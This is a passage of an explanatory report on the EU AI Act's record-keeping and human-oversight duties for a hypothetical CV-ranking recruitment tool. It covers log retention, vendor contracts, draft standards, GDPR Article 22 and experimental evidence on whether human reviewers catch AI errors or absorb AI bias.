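The employer can argue that the round ended in March, that the logs are for monitoring the tool, and that six months is long enough for that. The applicant can reply that a tool for choosing between people will foreseeably lead to discrimination claims, so an appropriate period should last as long as people can bring them. The three purposes in Article 12 support the employer's argument, while the Act's general aim of protecting fundamental rights supports the applicant's. No official guidance settles the point. In a member state where the deadline for such claims is longer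 than six months, an employer would be wise to keep the logs until the deadline has passed.

The vendor's technical documentation will still exist in November, but it contains nothing about applicant 217. If the employer has kept her CV and the vendor can still run version 4.2, they could score the CV again. A tool that always gives the same output for the same input would produce the same 41 points and warning about page two. Her rank would be harder to recover because it depended on the other 399 CVs. If her CV is gone too, nobody can find out that the tool never read her work experience.

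Losing the log may hurt the employer more than the applicant. Under EU equality law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. A log entry about an unreadable page would embarrass the employer, but it would support a non-discriminatory explanation for the applicant's low score.

If she had complained in month five, the employer should have stopped the deletion. AESIA's non-binding guide advises against destroying logs involved in legal proceedings without authorisation. A letter of complaint is not yet a legal proceeding, but an employer that receives a complaint and then deletes the relevant log will find that hard to explain in court.

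### When the vendor holds all the logs

Many vendors run their tools on their own servers, and recruiters use them through a web page. If the logs stay on those servers, Article 26(6) does not seem to require the employer to keep any. The vendor must keep them under Article 19, and the employer depends on the vendor for access to them.

That reading equates control with possession, but the Act does not define control. If the contract lets the employer download the logs or order their deletion, the employer arguably controls them wherever they are. The GDPR supports this view. Under it, the employer will usually be the "controller", which decides why and how to use the applicants' data, and the vendor will be a "processor", which must follow the employer's instructions. The AI Act does not adopt this test, but it would be odd if an employer could give binding instructions about a file and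 still not control it. On this wider reading, both companies may control the same log, and the employer would have to make sure the vendor does not delete it too early.

No article expressly entitles the employer to a copy of the logs. Article 13(3)(f) comes closest, but it requires only a description of the mechanisms that the system includes. An employer should therefore use the contract to secure:

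- a way to export the logs in a readable form
- a fixed retention period
- notice before the vendor deletes anything
- a right to stop deletion when a complaint arrives

Insolvency is a further risk. Article 18(2) requires member states to decide how technical documentation will stay available to authorities if a provider goes bankrupt or closes down, but Article 19 has no equivalent rule for logs. If the vendor fails four months after the recruitment round, the only record of the 400 scores may be lost with its servers.

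### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A log of 400 applications contains personal data about 400 people, most of whom will never work for the employer. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law "provides otherwise", but the GDPR sets no specific retention period, so it probably doesn't override the minimum. It mainly limits longer retention. An employer that wants to keep logs for three years needs a reason of its own, such as defending itself against claims that applicants could still bring, and that reason no longer applies once the deadlines for those claims have passed.

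Data protection also limits what the log should contain. In AESIA's example of a tool for staff promotions, the log includes each candidate's education, experience and skills, as well as alerts when the tool often promotes people of a particular gender or ethnic group. Such alerts could reveal discrimination, but they depend on data about ethnicity, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions. Copying the whole profile into the log creates a second file that the employer has to protect and eventually delete.

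A less intrusive log would hold a reference number and a digital fingerprint of the CV, a short code calculated from the file. If someone later produces a CV, the fingerprint shows whether it is the one the tool scored. But a deleted CV cannot be restored from its fingerprint, so the employer has to keep the CV and the fingerprint for the same time if it wants to answer a complaint. The employer can also replace names in the log with numbers and separately store the key that matches numbers to names. After the deadline for claims, it could destroy the key and keep the scores for monitoring, provided nobody can still identify the applicants from what remains.

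The draft international standard that iTeh Standards previews requires the system's technical documentation to explain how privacy limits logging and to include retention policies. It doesn't set the balance between logging and privacy, so two vendors could follow it and keep very different logs.

### How standards bodies and Spain's agency read the duty

Two draft standards cover logging, one international and one European. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one adapts it to the AI Act. In June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft, while the European text was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it.

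iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a preview of the European draft, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify two things: that the system matched the version placed on the market, and that it operated within its intended purpose. The definition mentions neither deployers nor the people affected, although another clause covers events that help deployers to monitor the system. A log could meet this definition and still leave the rejection of applicant 217 unexplained.

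The same draft may require longer retention than the six-month minimum. The provider must consider whether the harm from each hazardous situation it has identified is irreversible. If so, the logs must cover the period until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the victim is unaware of it, and a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination for a long time. A provider that treats the loss of an interview as reversible because a court can award compensation should expect an authority to question this, since money does not give the applicant the job.

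The international draft covers a broader range of purposes for logs. iTeh Standards' preview lists "user redress" as a possible objective of logging and a user's decision to override the system as an event that can be logged. These are only examples, and risk is the main basis for choosing what to record. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so the employer has good reason to tell the vendor which fields it lacked when it handled its first complaint.

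The European draft could become final with few changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets the standards bodies skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. If they do this for the logging standard, the narrow definition of traceability may stay in the final text even if national bodies object to it.

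Neither draft logging standard yet gives the vendor a legal presumption that its logs comply. The quality management standard is further ahead, having become a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A quality management system must include record-keeping procedures, but that requirement does not specify what a log entry should contain.

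The Spanish guide describes a broader duty than either draft does. In its promotion example, AESIA puts the evaluators' comments, the final decision and the reasons for it in the same log as the scores. This is sensible record-keeping, and it would have helped applicant 217, but it is misleading as an account of Article 12. That article covers events that the system records automatically, which include a manager's reasons only if the manager enters them into the system. AESIA does say that its examples are illustrative, and it plans to update the guide to reflect the Omnibus.

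The guide may still have influence outside Spain. *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, AESIA's web page for the series, describes the guides as a basis for the Commission's working group to draft European ones. If the Commission copied the promotion example, employers would come under pressure to record reasons that the Act does not expressly require them to record.

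### Why a complete log can still fail as evidence

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 87 obligations. It finds that most concern organisational processes or documentation, and only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI. A company can therefore hold many records and still be unable to prove the fact at issue in a dispute.

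Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this concern into a test for AI agents, which choose their own sequence of actions. The test applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human could intervene. Janssen argues that answering such a question requires a record that links the events to the relevant legal categories and shows the relationship on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time. Without both, even a complete log that is protected against tampering is not enough.

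The CV tool is simpler than an agent, but the same argument applies. Suppose the log shows that the recruiter received the ranking at 10:02 and that the system sent 360 rejection emails at 10:05. Three minutes is not enough to read 360 CVs, so the log is good evidence that nobody reviewed them individually. It does not show whether the recruiter could have stopped the emails. The record would also have to include who could override the ranking and until when, which is why the example entry has a field for this.

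Janssen deliberately does not claim that a record with the right contents is true, that the person with authority is competent and acts in time, or that Article 12 requires such records. The test excludes questions of fairness and discrimination, because these depend on patterns across many cases. The test would help establish whether the recruiter could have intervened for applicant 217, but not whether the tool disadvantages people of her ethnic origin. An expert would need to compare the scores of many applicants to answer that.

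One objection is that the argument is close to a truism, since obviously nobody can prove something from a record that lacks the necessary information. An authority can also look beyond the log by questioning the recruiter, reading the company's access rules and testing whether the override button works. Janssen concedes that the test would be trivial if companies' existing records contained the necessary information, and proposes an experiment to find out whether they do. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one with a plain action log, one with a log that also shows where information came from, and one with the full record. If the first panel did about as well as the third, the test would be wrong or trivial. Janssen has not yet reported any results.

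## Human oversight: what the law asks of the overseer and the employer

Human oversight under the AI Act means that a high-risk system is supervised by people who can understand it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 14 requires the vendor in the invented example to design its CV-ranking tool so that people can oversee it. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign people who are fit to oversee it. Neither article specifies how many CVs an overseer must read or how long to spend on each.

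### What the vendor must make possible

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating an advisory ranking as the final result.

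Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, alone or together. The provider builds some into the system where this is technically feasible, such as a warning when the tool cannot read a page. It identifies others for the employer, as deployer, to carry out, such as reading a sample of low-ranked CVs. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures (Article 13(3)(d)), so measures that are not built into the system still bind the employer.

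Article 9(5) limits how much a provider can leave to deployers. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and must consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. If a warning about unreadable pages is easy to add, the provider should add it instead of telling recruiters to check every file.

Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The recruitment examples below are illustrations, because the Act gives none.

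| The overseer must be able to | In the CV tool, for example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A notice that the vendor tested the tool only on German-language CVs |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder, beside the ranking, of errors the tool has made |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that 41 out of 100 measures similarity to the job description, not the chance of success |
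| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that sends an applicant to interview whatever her rank |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A control that halts the ranking and holds back unsent rejections |

The vendor must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the tool, but it need not show that they resist it. AESIA's (2025) non-binding guide to human oversight goes further and recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users notice.

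Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor's face with that of a banned fan, two people would each have to confirm the match before staff turned the visitor away. EU or national law can lift this requirement on the ground that it is disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to arrest or detention.

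### Whom the employer must assign

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the qualitative aspects of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

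The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published a more concrete list. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for those institutions, not a test of compliance, but a private employer could use it to give the four terms some content:

- **Competence:** the employer has written down what skills the role needs, and the recruiter knows the field well enough to judge a CV.
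- **Training:** the recruiter has practised on known failures of the tool, and trains again when an update changes how it works.
- **Authority:** the job description states that the recruiter may override the ranking, and the recruiter can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.
- **Support:** the recruiter has a maximum workload, no competing tasks while reviewing, and someone to turn to when a case is disputed.

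Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise its resources when it implements the vendor's oversight measures. The employer can assign oversight to the recruiter, an HR manager or a team, and nothing in the wording requires the overseer to be an employee. However it organises oversight, the employer must still carry out the vendor's measures.

Deployers that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights must describe in that assessment how they implement oversight (Article 27(1)(e)). The employer in the example does not have to do this assessment, so an authority may find no document explaining who was supposed to oversee the tool.

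### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The Omnibus weakened this duty. As Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows, organisations must now take measures only "to support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The measures must still take account of people's existing knowledge, the context of use and the people on whom the organisation will use the system.

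The practical change may be small. *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), a Dutch guide that predates the amendment, noted that organisations did not have to measure each person's AI literacy or obtain certificates. It also warned that an authority assessing an incident could hold a demonstrable lack of literacy against the organisation, for instance if poor training caused the incident. That warning probably still holds, because authorities must consider negligence when they set fines.

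For overseers of high-risk systems, Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it requires the people assigned to have the training they need. An employer that gives all staff a one-hour course on AI might satisfy Article 4 but would still breach Article 26(2) if the recruiter overseeing a ranking tool never learned what the tool cannot do. The Act sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 but leaves the penalties for breaching Article 4 to member states.

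### In the loop without overseeing anything

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles that are both often called "human in the loop" by what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process could not produce a decision, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. A recruiter has this role when a tool waits for their approval before rejecting anyone. If the process would produce a decision anyway, but the person could prevent or change it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. This is the recruiter's role if the tool sends rejections after an hour unless the recruiter objects.

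Baum and Laux argue that oversight belongs to the corrective role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A recruiter who must click "approve" 400 times is in the loop, because nothing happens without the click, but to be an overseer, the recruiter would need the preparation and capacity to notice when the tool is wrong.

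One person can be both a gate and a switch. Suppose the invented employer's recruiter chooses whom to invite (the gate), while the system automatically rejects everyone else on Friday unless the recruiter intervenes (the switch). Baum and Laux warn that combining the roles creates conflicts of interest and a danger of automation bias, because someone who has to complete a process may be too involved to criticise it. They suggest having a separate person review patterns across many decisions, and designing the system to show where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A manager who checks the logs monthly would be too late to help applicant 217, whose experience the tool could not read, but could have the fault fixed before the next round.

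The Act does not separate overseers from decision-makers so clearly. Article 14(5) treats confirmation by two people as an oversight measure, but nobody may act on a match without it, so those people are gates. Article 14(4) also expressly mentions systems that inform people's decisions, so its drafters apparently expected some overseers to be the decision-makers. Baum and Laux acknowledge that they are not trying to explain the Act's terms. An authority can make more use of their narrower point that a compulsory click is evidence that somebody was present, while Article 26(2) also requires competence, training, authority and support.

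### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that a decision is not solely automated if meaningful human intervention comes before it. It also explains that if an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can demand human intervention afterwards.

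| Role | What the person does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary step in a decision | Approves each output before it takes effect | Depends on the process |
| Overseer under the AI Act | Supervises the system and can intervene | To reduce the system's risks |
| Reviewer before a decision, under the GDPR | Considers the individual case | To prevent a solely automated decision |
| Reviewer after a decision, under the GDPR | Reconsiders the case on request | To protect the person affected |

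Complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. An employer may satisfy Article 26(2) by having a well-trained HR manager watch the ranking tool on a dashboard, able to stop it at any time, but if the tool rejects applicants automatically, each rejection is still solely automated. Conversely, a recruiter who carefully reads every CV makes the decisions human, but the employer breaches Article 26(2) if that recruiter has had no training on the tool.

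Baum and Laux suggest that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22, whose wording addresses only whether a human took part. Their comparison fits that wording, but authorities apply Article 22 more strictly. The Dutch draft quotes joint European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and any oversight must be more than "a token gesture". According to a Dutch government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Court of Justice also held in its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring that a decision can be automated even if a human takes the final step, when the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score.

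### How authorities read "meaningful" and "effective"

The most detailed official discussion is the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which expressly offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is not a mere formality, and "effective" when that involvement has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The EDPS's views carry particular weight for EU institutions, because it also supervises them under the AI Act, but are only persuasive for a private employer.

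The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate an output, real power to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risks for the people affected. The first two correspond broadly to the vendor's duties under Article 14, and the power to override corresponds to "authority" in Article 26(2). The Act has no equivalent of fitting intentions. A skilled recruiter who shares the tool's bias against applicants with career breaks could meet every express requirement in Article 26(2) without correcting that bias.

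The definition of "effective" also demands more than Article 14, which requires that people *can* effectively oversee a system. If the tool makes no mistakes in a hiring round and an attentive recruiter changes nothing, it is hard to identify a tangible impact on the outcome. Baum and Laux handle this case better. They count watching without intervening as part of oversight, because the person would have stopped any bad output.

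The Dutch authority focuses on the individual decision. According to its draft, assessors must consider all relevant information, which can include facts the algorithm did not process. If they cannot do this, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, and an assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. By that standard, a recruiter has reviewed applicant 217's case if they open her CV and find the unread page, but not if they see only her score. The authority also accepts that assessors have biases of their own, so giving them more information does not always improve a decision.

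The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and monitoring of override rates among the guidance's requirements. The guidance interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, but a regulator applying Article 26(2) of the AI Act could reasonably borrow what it says about workload and the power to override, since the same recruiter will often have to satisfy both laws.

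AESIA's guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and is more useful on design than on responsibility. It interprets the paragraph on automation bias as giving final responsibility for a decision to the people who interact with the system. This is misleading about the Act's duties, which fall on the provider and the deployer, not on an individual recruiter. The EDPS's checklist takes the sounder approach that, after a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause and correct it instead of finding a scapegoat.

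### Must the overseer review every case, or ever override?

The AI Act does not generally require an overseer to review every case. Article 14 requires the system to *enable* people to disregard or override an output, and Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign suitable people. Only the biometric rule requires human confirmation before anyone acts on an output, which suggests that the legislature did not intend the same for recruitment or credit. AESIA also considers human intervention in every decision cycle neither possible nor desirable in many cases. It adds that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it must have.

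Even on this reading, the better view is that the overseer must actually supervise the system, though not necessarily each decision. Other parts of Article 26 count against the argument that an employer complies by naming a qualified overseer who then does nothing. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, which may require a recruiter to read a sample, and must monitor how the tool operates. It would also be strange to require "necessary support" for a task that nobody has to perform.

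The Act also does not require a minimum number of overrides. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch draft expects assessors to use their authority when necessary, but how often that is depends on the cases they see. If a recruiter accepts all 400 of the tool's recommendations, either the tool was right or the recruiter was not checking, and the override rate alone cannot show which. A target rate would encourage recruiters to change results at random. A high rate is also a bad sign. The EDPS's checklist says that a system needing frequent intervention should not be in use until its faults are fixed.

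The employer can get better evidence by planting errors, for example by inserting ten test CVs with obviously wrong scores. A low override rate on real applications is reassuring if the recruiter catches nine of them, but not if the recruiter catches none. The EDPS's checklist recommends such tests where they harm nobody, along with checking how operators decide without the system and auditing a sample of logs. Its example sampling rate is 10%, or 40 of the 400 applications, and the sample should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

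Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, is more pessimistic about enforcement. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that Article 14 demands a capability that regulators can hardly verify. They can see that an employer appointed and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person could catch an error. The criticism applies well to an inspection that checks only certificates and job descriptions. An authority can learn considerably more from planted-error results, review times and access rights if the employer has kept the records.

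### Forty seconds per CV

Suppose the employer gives its recruiter 40 seconds to review each of the 400 CVs, about four and a half hours in total. No provision sets a minimum time. According to the EDPS's paper, the time needed depends on the task. For example, confirming that a picture shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Forty seconds may be enough to see that the tool missed a forklift licence, but probably not to judge whether running a family shop counts as management experience.

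"Necessary support" in Article 26(2) most naturally includes enough time, so an employer that expects judgements of the second kind at this speed is probably in breach. The employer's targets could weaken review further. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The EDPS reports that many processed the notices without proper review, under policies and targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

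In the same four and a half hours, the recruiter could instead read 40 CVs from across the ranking, spending nearly seven minutes on each. This is probably better oversight of the tool, because a careful reading is more likely to reveal what it systematically misses. But nobody would have considered the other 360 applicants. If the employer rejects them on their rank alone, it has a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, unless an exception applies. The employer therefore needs to consider the GDPR as well as the AI Act when choosing a review method.

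### A junior who may not overrule the ranking

The easiest case is a junior recruiter who reads the CVs properly but has been told never to change the tool's ranking. The junior lacks the authority that Article 26(2) expressly requires. If the junior is the only overseer, the employer is in breach, even if the vendor did everything right by supplying an override button.

The employer could comply by letting the junior refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague who can overrule the tool, provided the colleague can decide them before the system sends its rejections. The senior colleague would then be the overseer with authority, and would need the training and time to handle the referrals.

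It is harder to detect when overseers have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who read only the formal rules would have concluded that the advisers had authority, but the purpose of Article 26(2) supports looking at whether they could use it.

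### A manager who must justify only disagreements

A hiring manager can accept the tool's recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to override it. The Act does not forbid this, and there is a sensible reason to require the paragraph. The EDPS's checklist recommends recording and analysing every override, and written reasons help the vendor find faults. The manager also has the formal authority that the junior lacked.

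Disagreeing with an algorithm is harder than agreeing with it. The Dutch draft describes an assessor who interviews a candidate and doubts their leadership qualities, then begins to doubt that judgement because an algorithm has given the candidate a nine. The score looks precise, while the assessor's impression is hard to put into words. A duty to justify only disagreements makes disagreeing harder still, particularly if the manager expects to be blamed for an override that turns out badly.

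The rule alone probably does not breach Article 26(2). The employer's position is much weaker if managers almost never override the tool and also miss planted errors, because its own procedure is then a likely cause of the failure. Requiring one line of reasons for every decision, whether or not the manager agrees with the tool, would remove most of the imbalance. It would also record why the employer rejected each applicant, which the logs do not show.

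## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The AI Act's oversight duty assumes that a competent person who knows about automation bias and has the power to intervene will notice and correct bad outputs often enough to reduce harm. But a recruiter, for example, may not notice that a CV-ranking tool is wrong, may notice and defer to it anyway, or may overturn so many good rankings that the review does more harm than good. Researchers have tested each possibility in experiments, and the results only weakly support the assumption.

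### How many errors people notice

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

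Reviewers catch some kinds of AI error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with errors planted by the researchers. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only if they understood the rules for counting emissions. Each percentage comes from very few tables, so one unusually hard case may explain part of the difference. Even so, a recruiter is probably more likely to notice a missing forklift licence than a wrong judgement about what counts as management experience.

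People also correct less when correcting takes work. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did, but they were no less accurate, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. This supports the earlier concern about managers who must justify only their disagreements with a tool. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

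A reviewer who catches many AI errors can still make the results worse by also overturning correct advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Depending on how much the screen showed them, they overturned 35% to 44% of the wrong advice and 23% to 32% of the right advice. Their final answers were correct 62% to 67% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

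The participants were not professional car dealers, and a good recruiter probably knows more about CVs than they knew about car prices. But the result is consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, since a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI.

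Oversight under the Act is meant to reduce risks to people rather than raise average accuracy, so this comparison is also not quite the one that matters. A recruiter who makes the shortlist slightly less accurate overall but stops a run of discriminatory rejections may still be a useful overseer.

### Professionals who knew the tool could discriminate

The closest test of the Act's assumption comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, recruited in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

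About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the AI gave each characteristic.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic AI's bias affected their decisions. Professionals who decided without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian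 applicants.

These professionals rejected much of the tool's advice and still passed on its bias, so an employer cannot treat frequent overrides as proof that its recruiters are independent of the tool. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

The experiment has important limits. Every professional who used the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the AI more without it. The HR professionals also earned more if the person they chose did well in an arithmetic task. The generic AI predicted this better than the fair one (91% accuracy against 85%), so resisting it could cost them money. Real hiring may involve a similar conflict, since the 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests before their own view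 of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

### CV screening with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied a task much like the invented recruiter's. They gave 528 online participants in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, of whom two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the purpose of the study.

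Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When a simulated AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates, participants favoured the same group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. When the simulated bias was milder and closer to what the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices matched it almost exactly.

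This arrangement is common. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

The 90% figure shows how easily people adopt an AI tool's bias, but it is weaker evidence about whether they miss errors in front of them. The four candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who followed the AI did not make a visible mistake about any of them. Each participant also saw the most extreme bias in only one scenario, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. Overseers who review one applicant at a time face a similar problem, because discrimination may be visible only across many applicants.

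Most participants had little or no hiring experience, all the candidates were men, and the AI gave simple recommendations instead of scores. Professional recruiters might do better, but participants who had hired before did not resist the bias noticeably more than the others.

Evidence from recruiting is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares shortlists on a gender-fairness score, where a higher number is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters chose among them, the score rose to 0.791, close to the 0.813 recruiters achieved when searching without the AI. The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates by hand. Wilson and colleagues' participants could not do this, because they had only five candidates and four minutes.

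### Over-reliance and selective reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice because it comes from the tool. Selective reliance means accepting advice only when it fits one's own prejudice. An employer may be able to reduce over-reliance by giving reviewers more time or asking them to form their own view first. Neither measure would do much about selective reliance, because the reviewer is already applying their own prejudiced judgement.

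In 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published the best-known study of selective reliance, which they call "selective adherence". In their Dutch experiments, people did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert, but they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, run soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had drawn attention to discriminatory algorithms.

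Gaudeul and colleagues conclude by describing "algorithm aversion" rather than automation bias. They say professionals overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. Their statistical results support a weaker claim. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with or without an AI, so on these figures the AI did not change the influence of their prejudices.

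Wilson and colleagues found something closer to over-reliance, since participants followed the AI whether its bias matched common racial stereotypes or went against them. However, in an exploratory analysis of participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, extreme bias in line with stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, while bias against stereotypes changed them by 49%. People may be better at discounting a bias they already recognise.

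The hypothetical employer should therefore check how many rankings its recruiter overturns and which ones. If the recruiter mostly moves up low-ranked applicants with German names and leaves those with Turkish names where they are, the overrides are making the process less fair.

### Twenty wrong rankings out of 400

To see how much depends on the reviewer, suppose that the tool's 400 rankings amount to recommendations to invite or not invite each applicant, and that 20 of them are wrong. The recruiter reviews all 400. An applicant gets the right result when the recruiter catches an error, and the wrong one when the recruiter overturns a correct recommendation.

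If the recruiter catches a share *c* of the 20 errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the 380 good recommendations, the number of wrong results is 20 × (1 − *c*) + 380 × *f*.

| Good recommendations wrongly overturned | Wrong results if the recruiter catches 30% of errors | Wrong results if the recruiter catches 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6 |
| 1% (about 4) | 18 | 10 |
| 5% (19) | 33 | 25 |

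Without review, 20 results would be wrong. A recruiter who catches 70% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the good recommendations increases that number, because good recommendations far outnumber bad ones. To reduce it, this recruiter must overturn fewer than 3.7% of the good recommendations. A recruiter who catches only 30% of the errors must overturn fewer than 1.6%.

Both catch rates are realistic given Beck and colleagues' results for harder and easier errors. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study overturned at least 23% of good advice, and the same rate here would add about 86 new errors. That rate probably doesn't carry over, because their AI was wrong 25% of the time, compared with 5% for this tool, and people may overrule a more accurate tool less often.

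The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. Wrongly inviting someone takes an hour of the employer's time, but someone wrongly rejected may miss out on a job. An employer could reduce the more serious harm by letting the recruiter add people to the tool's shortlist but not remove them. This works only if the number of interviews isn't fixed, because with only ten slots, each person the recruiter adds displaces someone else.

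### Green's critique and the replies to it

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies ask of them, so these policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposed that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

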